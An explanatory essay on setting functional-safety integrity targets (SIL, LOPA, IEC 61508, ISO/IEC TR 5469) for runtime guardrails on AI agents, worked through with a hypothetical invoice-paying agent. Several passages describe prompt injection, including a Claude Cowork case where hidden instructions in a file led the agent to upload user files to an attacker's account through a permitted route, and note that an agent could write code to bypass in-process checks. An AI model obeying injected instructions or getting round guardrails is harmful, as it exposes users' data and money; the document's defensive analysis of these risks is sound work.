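# Formal assurance requirements for individual guardrails on AI agents

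## Background: agents, guardrails and reliability targets

A formal assurance requirement calls for evidence that a protective mechanism is as reliable as it needs to be. Engineers of chemical plants, railways and industrial robots put such requirements on some protective functions, such as emergency shutdown, but not on others. The same choice now arises for the permission checks, content filters, spending limits, human approvals and stop switches that companies put around AI agents. Making that choice requires vocabulary from two fields: the engineering of software built on language models, and functional safety, which deals with protective systems on dangerous equipment.

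### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps, with limited human input. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a request to run an outside action such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the action and adds the result to the model's input. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model either calls a tool or answers in words at each step, and every tool's output influences later steps.

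Nobody writes an agent's sequence of steps in advance, and the same agent may take different steps on the same task from one run to the next. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a developer therefore has no single behaviour to verify before release. The model also receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a document or email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

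### Where a guardrail sits, and the main kinds

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism outside the agent's model that checks, limits, blocks or stops what the agent does while it is running. It usually sits between the tool call and the action. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, calls this point the tool-dispatch boundary, where software can still inspect an action before it has any outside effect. Besides allowing an action, a guardrail there can block, rewrite or escalate it (*What Can Be Enforced?*, 2026), or delay it (Koch, 2026).

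Because of the word "outside" in this definition, training a model to behave well does not count as a runtime guardrail, although it makes a bad tool call less likely. A check that runs inside the agent's own program is a doubtful case because, as Kaptein and colleagues note, an agent that can write code could in principle write code to bypass it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "safeguard" for any protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which would include training.

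A symbolic guardrail applies explicit rules in ordinary code, so the same input always gets the same verdict. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, because the rule against this appears only in the agent's prompt. A few lines of code that compare the departure time with the current time before the cancellation runs would prevent this error. But the guarantee covers only what the rule checks. If an agent has permission both to read a database and to send email, a plain permission check cannot distinguish ordinary use of the two from a data leak.

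Developers use learned guardrails for checks that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a paragraph in an email is an attempt to give the agent orders. In a learned guardrail, a trained model, such as a classifier or a second language model, makes the judgment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how these guardrails produce both false positives, which make the agent less useful, and false negatives, which let malicious input through. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that automatic review in its coding agent, Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they run.

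With human approval, a person sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it. Claude Code originally asked permission for every command and file change. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since most of those requests may have deserved approval. Estimating reliability would require the share of *bad* requests that users approved, which is much harder to get.

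Containment limits what the agent can reach instead of judging each action. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can read files but can write only in its working folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Finally, a stop halts a running agent. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A stop works only if the user notices the problem, and it cannot reverse a payment that has gone out.

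Products often combine several kinds of guardrail. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a setting for its coding agent in which calls on a pre-approved list run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives about a thousand supplier invoices a month by email. An agent opens each one, compares it with the purchase order and, if the two match, calls a tool that pays the supplier through the company's bank. Koch's worked example is a similar procurement agent, with a list of approved vendors and human approval for purchases above €5,000. The hypothetical company uses the same threshold and has seven protections.

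| Protection | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Tells the agent to pay only invoices that match an order | Not a runtime guardrail |
| Filter for injected instructions | A classifier reads each email and attachment first and holds back any that seem to contain commands | Learned |
| List of approved payees | Code compares the account number in each payment call with a list that the agent cannot edit | Symbolic |
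| Payment limit | The bank's interface rejects any single payment above €20,000 | Containment, through a symbolic rule |
| Human approval | A clerk must release any payment above €5,000 | Human approval |
| Audit log | Records every invoice, tool call and verdict | Not a runtime guardrail |
| Stop switch | Lets finance staff cut the agent off from the bank | Stop |

The prompt instruction and the audit log don't meet the definition of a guardrail, though the company may well call all seven protections guardrails. The prompt instruction is part of the model's input, so nothing stops the payment if the model disregards it. Across three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found that agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were stated only in the prompt. The audit log records a wrongful payment but doesn't prevent it. Koch classes logs as assurance evidence, and the log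 is valuable in that role because without it nobody could tell how often the other protections work.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

The main general standard in functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers protective systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces the core definitions of IEC 61508. A *hazardous event* is an event that may result in harm. A *safety function* is a function meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event.

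For the invoice agent, one hazardous event is a payment to a fraudster's account. The payee check performs a safety function against this event, and the safe state is that the invoice remains unpaid. The check does not prevent the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice, which is a separate hazardous event. A guardrail's reliability is therefore meaningful only in relation to a specific hazardous event.

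IEC 61508 fits AI agents imperfectly. It defines harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, which covers a misdirected payment only loosely. The Bureau of Indian Standards document does mention that safety functions also reduce the risk of serious economic consequences. The vocabulary is still borrowed when applied to office software, but it is useful because using it requires precision.

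Omron, which makes industrial automation equipment, explains that IEC 61508 splits the specification of a safety function into what the function does and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. For a guardrail on payments, the first part could be "refuse payments to accounts that are not on the list" and the second "miss no more than one such payment in a hundred".

Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* distinguishes dangerous failures, which can leave the protection unable to act, from safe failures, which cannot. A payee check fails dangerously if it lets a fraudulent payment through, and safely if it blocks a legitimate supplier and delays their payment. The reliability figures in IEC 61508 concern dangerous failures, so a guardrail can meet a strict figure and still often block legitimate actions.

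Failures also differ in cause. Random hardware failures come from ageing and physical stress. A *systematic failure* results deterministically from a mistake in specification, design or operation, and only changing the design, procedures or documentation removes it. Software does not wear out, so as engineers moved safety functions into software, the field shifted its attention to systematic failures.

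Anthropic describes a flaw in a guardrail on its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The agent ran in a sealed environment whose network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account on those servers. The filter worked as its designers had specified, and it would have allowed the same upload every time until they changed it. They have since added a check that rejects any key except the session's own.

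### Putting a number on reliability

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. A demand on the payee check occurs when the agent tries to pay an account that is not on the list, which happens far less often than an invoice arrives. If the check lets through one such attempt in 50, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02. The *risk reduction factor* is the inverse, here 50, so the company makes one fiftieth of the wrongful payments it would make without the check.

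Software that always fails on the same inputs can still have a probability of failure, because nobody knows when those inputs will arrive. A guardrail's probability of failure therefore depends on the mix of demands placed on it. Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the mix can matter, with attacks succeeding about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a guardrail's.

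IEC 61508 groups required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two scales. One is for protective functions that wait for a rare event, and measures the probability that the function fails when the event occurs. The other is for functions that act constantly, and measures dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives speed control on machinery and burner control in furnaces as examples of the second kind, where a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. The bands below follow Rausand, with the risk reduction factor calculated from the probabilities.

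| Level | Needed rarely: probability of failure on demand | Needed rarely: risk reduction factor | Needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

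Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the dividing line at one demand a year. For the "rare" scale, the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, also requires demands to come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are periodic tests for hidden faults.

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten fails about once in ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ times an hour. At higher demand rates, the scales diverge quickly. Suppose fraudulent emails lead the invoice agent to attempt one payment a week to an unlisted account, and each payment that gets through counts as a dangerous failure. To stay under 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the payee check can miss only about one attempt in 600. That is still SIL 1, but about sixty times stricter per attempt than SIL 1 for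 a function needed rarely. Most guardrails on a busy agent probably face demands more than once a year, though the stop switch may be an exception.

Claude Code's automatic review has a catch rate of 83%, which means a miss rate of 17%. If the miss rate is treated as a probability of failure on demand, it is too high even for SIL 1, the loosest band. A classifier that caught 95% would fall within that band, but this alone would not qualify it for SIL 1. The level also sets how rigorous the development has to be, and ABB, an engineering company, includes the design's fault tolerance and its protection against systematic failure among the things to verify.

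### Required, actual and demonstrated reliability

A guardrail's actual, required and demonstrated reliability are different things, though people often confuse them. Actual reliability is how reliable the guardrail is in its setting, which nobody observes directly. Required reliability depends on the harm and how often it threatens to occur, not on how good the guardrail is. Stated as a number or a level, it is the guardrail's *integrity target*. Demonstrated reliability depends on evidence such as tests, proofs and operating records. ABB describes SIL verification as demonstrating that a safety function has met its target.

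Any of these can be present without the others. The company's payee check, a few lines of code, may be almost perfectly reliable even though nobody has set a target for it or tested whether the agent can reach the bank by another route. The supplier of the injection filter may offer a 95% catch rate on a test set as evidence, even though no requirement states what rate is needed. Company policy may require the stop switch to work 99 times in 100, even though nobody has pressed it since the day it was installed.

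None of these is a *rated* guardrail, meaning one with an integrity target and evidence that it meets the target. A deployed guardrail that lacks the target or the evidence is *best-effort*, or unrated. Some vendors use this term, including Cursor, which describes its pre-approved lists and its classifier as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". A best-effort guardrail may stop a great deal of harm, but no one has a basis for counting on a particular amount of protection from it. That matters most for a *credited* guardrail, one whose risk reduction counts in the argument that the agent is safe enough to use.

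In *What Can Be Enforced?*, "certified" safety means either that a guardrail enforces its policy, given fixed judgements about what violates it, or that a bound on the risk holds under stated statistical assumptions. An invoice agent with a certified guardrail could therefore still pay a fraudster if a clerk had mistakenly added the fraudster's account number to the approved list.

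## Which guardrails need a target

A guardrail needs an integrity target when the case for using the agent counts on it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company may use a system only if its risk is tolerable.
2. The case that the risk is tolerable counts on certain protective functions.
3. Whoever counts on a protective function has to show that it works well enough.
4. So every credited guardrail needs a target, and a guardrail may stay best-effort only if the case holds without it.

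### What it means to count on a guardrail

In IEC 61508, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The document from the Bureau of Indian Standards defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, judged by the current state of the art. Engineers therefore assess and reduce the risk repeatedly until they can accept what remains, and they don't have to show that nothing can go wrong. For the invoice agent, someone in the company has to decide how much the company can afford to lose to wrongful payments in a year. Many companies would never write this figure down, but they still accept some unknown level of loss when they switch the agent on.

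The same document gives an order of preference for reducing risk: first design the danger out, then add guards and protective devices, and finally inform the users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. If the invoice agent had no access to the bank and only sorted invoices into folders, it could not pay a fraudster, and the company would need no guardrail against that. Once the agent can pay, the company's case for safety has to depend on something that stops bad payments.

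IEC 61508 calls a system safety-related if it performs a required safety function and its designers intend it to provide the reliability that function needs, alone or with other measures. Because the definition includes intent, two companies could run identical payee checks and only one check would be safety-related. This would happen if one company relied on its check, while the other added it as a precaution and had a person review every payment the agent made.

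An unsupported claim about a guardrail can make the whole case wrong. Suppose the company claims that its payee check cuts wrongful payments to one fiftieth, but the check only halves them. The company then loses 25 times what it agreed to accept, while its paperwork still lists the risk as tolerable.

A developer can sometimes show that a function works without measuring how often it fails. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, circulated for a vote as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), assumes that systematic failures generally cannot be given a probability. A developer may still claim the target for a function after meeting all of the standard's requirements. Records that a guardrail ran are weaker evidence than meeting those requirements. The approval token, requester's identity and timestamp that Koch lists for human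 approval prove only that someone approved a particular purchase.

Taking partial credit for an untested guardrail can be sensible, but it still sets a target. Suppose the company assumes, without any formal test, that its injection filter catches at least half of the hidden commands in emails. "At least half" is then the filter's integrity target. The guess may be reasonable, but the company needs some reason to believe it, including when attackers adapt. The target need not be strict. The argument doesn't require every credited guardrail to reach a safety integrity level, and a guardrail that only has to stop half of the attempts falls well short of SIL 1.

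### Usage levels and technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards document, known internationally as ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, contains a scheme for deciding how to treat AI in or near a safety system. The scheme is not binding because it is an example in a technical report, but it comes closer than anything else in the functional safety literature to separating AI that needs full assurance from AI that does not. One of its two axes is the *usage level*, which depends on the AI's role. The right-hand column below applies each level to the invoice agent.

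| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example around the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A language model that blocks suspicious payments, where the case relies on its verdicts |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model that watches the payee check for faults and alerts an engineer |
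| B1 | Helps only in development, and the finished function can decide automatically | A coding model that writes the payee check |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the finished function cannot decide automatically | A coding model that writes the screen on which the clerk compares account numbers |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The injection filter, where the case does not rely on it |
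| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation | A model that summarises last month's spending from a copy of the records |

Level C nearly defines a best-effort guardrail. It includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The document's example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The injection filter lowers the demand rate on the payee check, because the check doesn't have to act on hidden commands that the filter blocks. The agent itself arguably belongs at level C too, because its mistakes create demands on the check.

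Level D requires separation, for example through a sandbox. An AI component does not reach level D just because its designers meant it to be harmless. If the spending model could write to the list of approved payees, it would no longer be at level D.

The other axis is the *technology class*, which depends on whether anyone knows how to assure the technology. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly fit class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods to cover the rest. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough. A single product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

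The class depends heavily on whether people can understand what the model has learned. If an engineer sets the parameters of a simple linear formula by hand, colleagues can review them like any other design decision, which makes class I possible. A neural network's parameters are usually too complex to review this way. A language model acting as judge therefore looks like a strong candidate for class III, although better methods could move it to another class.

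Combining the axes gives the following treatment:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing functional safety concepts apply | Existing concepts apply together with additional requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known at publication |
| Level D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development, but at level D it may keep learning in use.

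The class III gap extends to level C, which is awkward for best-effort guardrails. Taken literally, the table leaves a company with no recognised way to handle a language-model filter, even when the company's case does not rely on it. I think it is only half right to call this gap harmless on the grounds that a filter nobody relies on does not have to achieve any particular risk reduction.

 

A level C component can still affect the safety function indirectly, and a filter can do so by failing in unplanned ways. If it flags hundreds of harmless emails, staff may start forwarding invoices by hand, or the clerk may start approving payments without reading them. If it rewrites attachments to remove suspicious text, it could alter an account number. The case therefore has to hold both when the best-effort guardrail is absent and when it misbehaves. This is much easier to show than a catch rate,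 and ordinary measures help considerably, such as letting the filter hold back emails but never edit them.

### The draft third edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 noted in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains that the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, marks AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, but that the recommendation concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system. The edition gives little guidance on AI that performs the safety function itself.

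The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition. IEC closed the vote on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, on 13 November 2026 and still lists the edition as in development. The details below come from the drafts, so the published wording may differ.

The draft of Part 1 does not cover a system that can achieve tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 reliability to do so. This could exclude most guardrails on office agents. For a function that has to act often, SIL 1 begins at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years. A company that can tolerate one wrongful payment a year can use a payee check that fails about eleven times as often. If that check achieves tolerable risk on its own, IEC 61508 does not apply to it.

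Such a check still needs a target, because the company counts on it to meet the figure of one wrongful payment a year. The exclusion only means that the company must look elsewhere for rules on how to build and test the check. On a plain reading, a company also cannot escape the standard by spreading a large risk reduction across several weak guardrails, because then no single guardrail achieves tolerable risk alone.

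Developers can also apply the draft to part of a safety function, but the part does not receive a final SIL. With the payee check, for example, the function works only if the harness sends every payment call through the check, the code compares the numbers correctly, the list is right, and a refusal stops the payment. So a supplier of injection filters could not properly sell a "SIL 2 filter". A component can instead have a *systematic capability*, a grade of confidence in its protection against systematic failures. IEC says the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability.

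The draft of Part 1 adopts the technology classes for AI. It applies to class I software and, together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It does not list class III software. A note adds that the SIL concept can apply to hardware running software of any class. A company could therefore run a class III judge on SIL-rated computers, but the judge's verdicts would still have no SIL rating.

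The drafts disagree on whether the standard covers class III. BSI, the British standards body, published the scope of Part 3, on software, under the same title, and that scope includes class III in its list of covered software. The sentence looks unfinished, and it is hard to see how Part 3 could cover class III when Part 1 does not provide for it. Until the final text settles this, it is safer to plan around the narrower reading in Part 1.

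TS 22440 is the intended successor to TR 5469 and sets requirements instead of surveying the field. According to BSI, the project is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions. A payee check around a language model falls into the second category. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was at the committee draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. The route for class II software therefore depends on a specification that is still being developed.

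### A robot protocol that rates its functions one by one

TR 5469 and IEC 61508 provide concepts, but developers must classify their own functions. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* classifies functions for RCAN, an open protocol for controlling robots, including those that take commands from a language model. The document is uncertified guidance from a small project, whose reference software also has no independent certification. It is still useful because it gives a reason for each function's classification.

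Its test is whether the failure or absence of a function would make a hazardous event, such as unexpected movement near a person, more likely. A function does not pass if its failure affects only security, data integrity or accountability and has no direct effect on the probability of a hazardous mechanical event.

| Function | Safety-relevant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-stop when the network fails | Yes | Without it the robot could keep moving with nobody in control |
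| Local limits that remote commands cannot override | Yes | A faulty or compromised model could otherwise disable a protective stop |
| Priority for emergency messages | Yes | A stop signal could otherwise wait behind ordinary commands |
| Approval gate that blocks high-consequence actions | Yes | The robot could otherwise act without an operator's confirmation |
| Access control by role | No | Failure raises security risk but does not directly cause movement |
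| Audit log | No | Failure does not affect movement or stops |
| Record of which model is in use | No | Failure does not prevent a protective stop |
| Confidence gate | Depends on use | It matters if it blocks commands that could hurt someone |

The same guardrail can call for different designs depending on how much the system relies on it. For an approval gate that only supplements other protection, RCAN recommends a single channel made of well-tried components. If the gate is the main protection against some class of action, RCAN recommends two channels that monitor each other. In either case the gate has to fail safe, so that the action does not proceed if the operator cannot be reached or does not answer in time.

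RCAN also does not allow a software safe-stop to be the only credited measure where a hazard requires SIL 2 or SIL 3. It requires a hardware interlock as well. The safe-stop counts as a supplement to a hardware system only if the two share no software modules, power supply or input and output path.

RCAN's verdict on confidence gates is less convincing. One part of a confidence gate scores how sure the model is of a command, and the other blocks the command if the score is too low. RCAN treats the blocking as safety-relevant when people are nearby, but never the scoring. Yet if a command that deserved 0.40 scores 0.95, the gate lets it through, just as it would if the blocking had failed. Such an error makes a hazardous event more likely, so by RCAN's own test the scoring should count as safety-relevant. The draft of IEC 61508 supports this by directing designers to consider every element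 of a safety system, from sensors to actuators.

#### Access control when the harm is financial

RCAN's conclusion about access control does not apply to the invoice agent. The hazardous event there is a payment to a fraudster's account, which permissions directly guard against. If the agent gained the right to edit the list of approved payees, it could add the fraudster and then make the payment without failing the check. If it gained the clerk's right to release payments, it could approve its own payments. Both permissions would be safety-relevant under RCAN's general test, which is whether failure makes a hazardous event more likely, and they are excluded only because of the word "mechanical".

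The verdict is doubtful even for robots. RCAN requires the approval gate to check that a confirmation comes from someone with at least the operator's role, to prevent forged confirmations. This check is access control, and if it fails, a forged approval can trigger the movement the gate is meant to block. Part of the access control system therefore belongs to a safety-relevant function.

A permission that the company relies on is a credited guardrail and needs a target, whichever standard the company uses for the evidence. It is reasonable to want to treat security separately from safety, because security specialists have their own standards and a failure rate poorly describes an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The draft of IEC 61508 also leaves detailed security requirements to other standards. But it requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions,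 so a designer cannot leave stolen permissions out of the case by calling them a security matter.

### The invoice agent's seven protections

Suppose a company's agent receives one fraudulent email a week requesting payment to an account that is not on the approved list. Assume, pessimistically, that the agent tries to pay the full €20,000 that the bank allows every time. The company will accept an expected loss of €25,000 a year from such fraud, and its payee check misses one attempt in 50. About one of the 52 attempts a year gets through, so the expected annual loss is 52 × 1/50 × €20,000, or €20,800. This is below the company's limit, so the case holds.

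To find out which protections are credited, remove each one from the calculation in turn.

| Protection | Effect of removing it from the case | Needs a target for this event? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | None, since the case assumes that the agent tries to pay | No |
| Filter for injected instructions | None, since the case assumes that every fraudulent email gets through | No |
| List of approved payees | Expected loss rises to about €1 million a year | Yes |
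| Payment limit | A single payment could exceed the yearly tolerance | Yes |
| Human approval | None, since the case does not count on the clerk | No |
| Audit log | None, since it prevents no payment | No |
| Stop switch | None, since the payment has already gone out | No |

Five protections need no target here, but that depends on how the company estimated the number of attempts. A demand rate measured while a best-effort guardrail is running already includes that guardrail's effect. Suppose the company had instead counted attempts in the audit log and found only 26 a year. It might then accept a payee check that misses one attempt in 25, because 26 × 1/25 × €20,000 is again €20,800. But the log records attempts made while the filter was running and the model was following its prompt. If these kept half of the fraudulent emails from leading to an attempt, the company has relied on them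 without noticing. If they stop working, perhaps after an update to the model, attempts return to 52 a year and the expected loss doubles to €41,600.

The guardrails that get credit can also change when the tolerance changes. If the company lowered its tolerance to €10,000 a year, the payee check and the payment limit would no longer be enough. It could improve the check, or it could count on the clerk to stop any payment above €5,000 that the check misses, in which case human approval would need a target too. The Bureau of Indian Standards document says that people in the loop sometimes fail to reduce risk far enough and can add risks of their own, which is a reason not to assume that a human supervisor will meet a target. Its example is a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. A clerk could make the same kind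 of mistake by adding an account to the approved list because the check keeps refusing a payment to a familiar-looking supplier.

Which guardrails need a target depends on the hazardous event. The stop switch is useless against a single wrongful payment, but a fault in the harness might send hundreds of payments in an hour, each below the limit and to an approved supplier. If the company relies on staff to cut the agent off within half an hour, the switch needs a target that covers the whole sequence, from someone noticing the problem to the bank refusing the next payment. The audit log could also become part of a safety function if the company could recall payments within a day and relied on a daily review of the log to find the bad ones.

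The payee check does not prevent duplicate payments to a genuine supplier, so the company has only the instruction in the prompt to prevent them. The company may decide to tolerate this risk, since a genuine supplier will usually return the money. Otherwise, it needs to add and rate a new guardrail, such as code that compares each invoice number with those already paid.

If a company declared every guardrail best-effort, its case would have to hold with no guardrails at all, and in this example the company would have to accept losses of about €1 million a year. Setting a target for every guardrail would make some of them hard to update. RCAN calls for renewed analysis and testing after any change to a safety-relevant function, and a developer who had to do this for an injection filter would find it hard to update the filter as quickly as attackers change their methods. If the payee check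 can provide all the required protection by itself, the filter can stay best-effort and the developer can change it at will.

### Rating the whole agent instead

Some engineers would rate the agent as a whole rather than its individual guardrails. Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, treat the AI system as a black box when they ask whether it needs a SIL. Ordinary hazard analysis is based on the consequences of faulty behaviour, whatever technology is inside, so analysts can determine the SIL of an AI system by the same methods as for any other control system. A nursing robot that gives medicine would surely need one, and so would a self-driving car. Whether a data-processing system needs one depends on what people do with the results.

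This approach has several advantages for agents. The company cares about how much money it loses, not how any one guardrail performs. An agent can also cause harm through a combination of steps that each pass every check. And reviewing guardrails one at a time can miss events that no guardrail addresses, such as the duplicate payment. A rating for the whole agent would in principle cover all of these.

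The difficult part is the evidence. Braband and Schäbe work through a deliberately simple system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. They split SIL 1's failure budget of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm. The algorithm's 0.05 has to cover α + 2γ. Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with pessimistic estimates of the averages and spreads that the system has learned, and 2γ allows for the chance that the true values are worse than those estimates. If α is 0.025 and γ is 0.0125, the sum is 0.05.

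Even this calculation depends on the assumption that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which Braband and Schäbe warn a real project would have to justify. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for the emails that suppliers and fraudsters might send to an invoice agent. Braband and Schäbe also find that the analysis becomes harder as the model becomes more flexible, and language models are among the most flexible.

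Operating experience could in theory replace the analysis. By one estimate, SIL 1 would require 3 million hours without failure, which is over 340 years for a single agent. A thousand copies could accumulate those hours in about four months, but the hours would count together only if the copies and their surroundings were similar enough and the developer did not replace the model in the meantime.

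Braband and Schäbe see two main options. Either the AI system has no critical consequences and needs no SIL, or a sufficiently simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks its dangerous decisions and blocks them. The second option avoids rating the whole agent by assigning the target to a guardrail that is simple enough to assess and fully responsible for safety. The payee check is such a guardrail.

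They also suggest that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. A safety case that exempts the AI for this reason depends on the human, so someone has to show that people notice errors in time and act on them.

A simple checker can only block what a simple rule can recognise. For example, code can compare an account number with a list, but it cannot judge whether an approved supplier delivered the goods on an invoice. Where no simple checker exists, the company can limit what the agent can do, accept the risk, or try to gather evidence for a learned guardrail, which is harder. The company also has to examine the whole agent to know which events need a checker. The hazard analysis and the tolerable loss therefore apply to the whole agent, and the integrity targets apply to the guardrails that keep losses within that limit.

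## How the target for one guardrail is set

A guardrail's integrity target depends on how often harm would occur without it and how often the company can accept that harm. Engineers in process industries such as chemicals and oil often calculate the target with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), a method that Dow and other companies developed with the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the 1990s. The arithmetic works just as well for an AI agent, but the inputs are harder to determine because someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable and estimate how often attackers will try.

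### Layer of protection analysis

An analyst takes one hazardous event and goes through five steps:

1. List the initiating events, which are the things that could lead to the hazardous event if nothing stopped them.
2. Estimate how many times a year each one occurs.
3. Multiply each frequency by the probabilities that the existing protective layers fail, and add up the results.
4. Choose a tolerable frequency for the harm.
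5. Divide the tolerable frequency by the total from step 3. If the answer is below 1, the system needs a further layer, and the answer is the highest probability of failure on demand that this layer may have.

For a single initiating event, Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the calculation in step 3 as:

frequency of hazardous event = frequency of initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

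Each p is the probability that one layer fails when needed. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) works through an example based on the Buncefield fuel terminal in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded. Staff at an imaginary site fill tanks 50 times a year and open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires delayed ignition (probability 0.8) and calm weather (0.03). The site has three protective layers: an alarm, an operator's check and an automatic trip, each of which fails one time in ten. The wrong-tank error therefore leads to an explosion about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. Chambers sets the tolerable frequency at 10⁻⁷ a year because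 an explosion could harm people outside the site, so a fourth layer may fail at most one time in 60, which falls within SIL 1.

But a tank can also overflow for four other reasons, such as a faulty gauge or a ship that pumps too much fuel. All five causes together would lead to an explosion about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, so the new layer can be allowed to fail at most once in 220 times, which is SIL 2. Chambers, who has reviewed such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for 20 years, warns that analysts who treat each cause separately are likely to set the target too low.

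The example also shows how LOPA treats weak layers. The alarm gets no credit when the cause is a faulty gauge, because it reads the same gauge. The alarm and the trip do not conform to the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, so the analyst may assume at best that each fails one time in ten. Even that assumption would be too generous for some AI guardrails, such as Claude Code's automatic review, which has a 17% miss rate.

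### The invoice agent's target

The invoice company tolerated a loss of €25,000 a year, or 1.25 wrongful payments of €20,000 each. With 52 attempts at such payments a year, its payee check could therefore miss at most one in 42.

Suppose the company now raises the payment limit to €250,000 so that the agent can pay building contractors, and fraudsters respond by trying to obtain a payment of that size once a day. The company still tolerates a loss of €25,000 a year, which now means one successful fraud every ten years. With 365 attempts and 0.1 tolerable successes a year, all the layers together may miss at most 1 attempt in 3,650.

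If the clerk who approves large payments misses 1 bad payment in 10, independently of the other layers, those layers must together miss no more than 1 in 365. If the payee check is the only other credited guardrail, its target is 1 in 365.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Attempts | The clerk misses | The other layers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 1 in 10 | 1 in 365 |
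| 1 a day | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,825 |
| 10 a day | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,650 |
| 10 a day | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18,250 |

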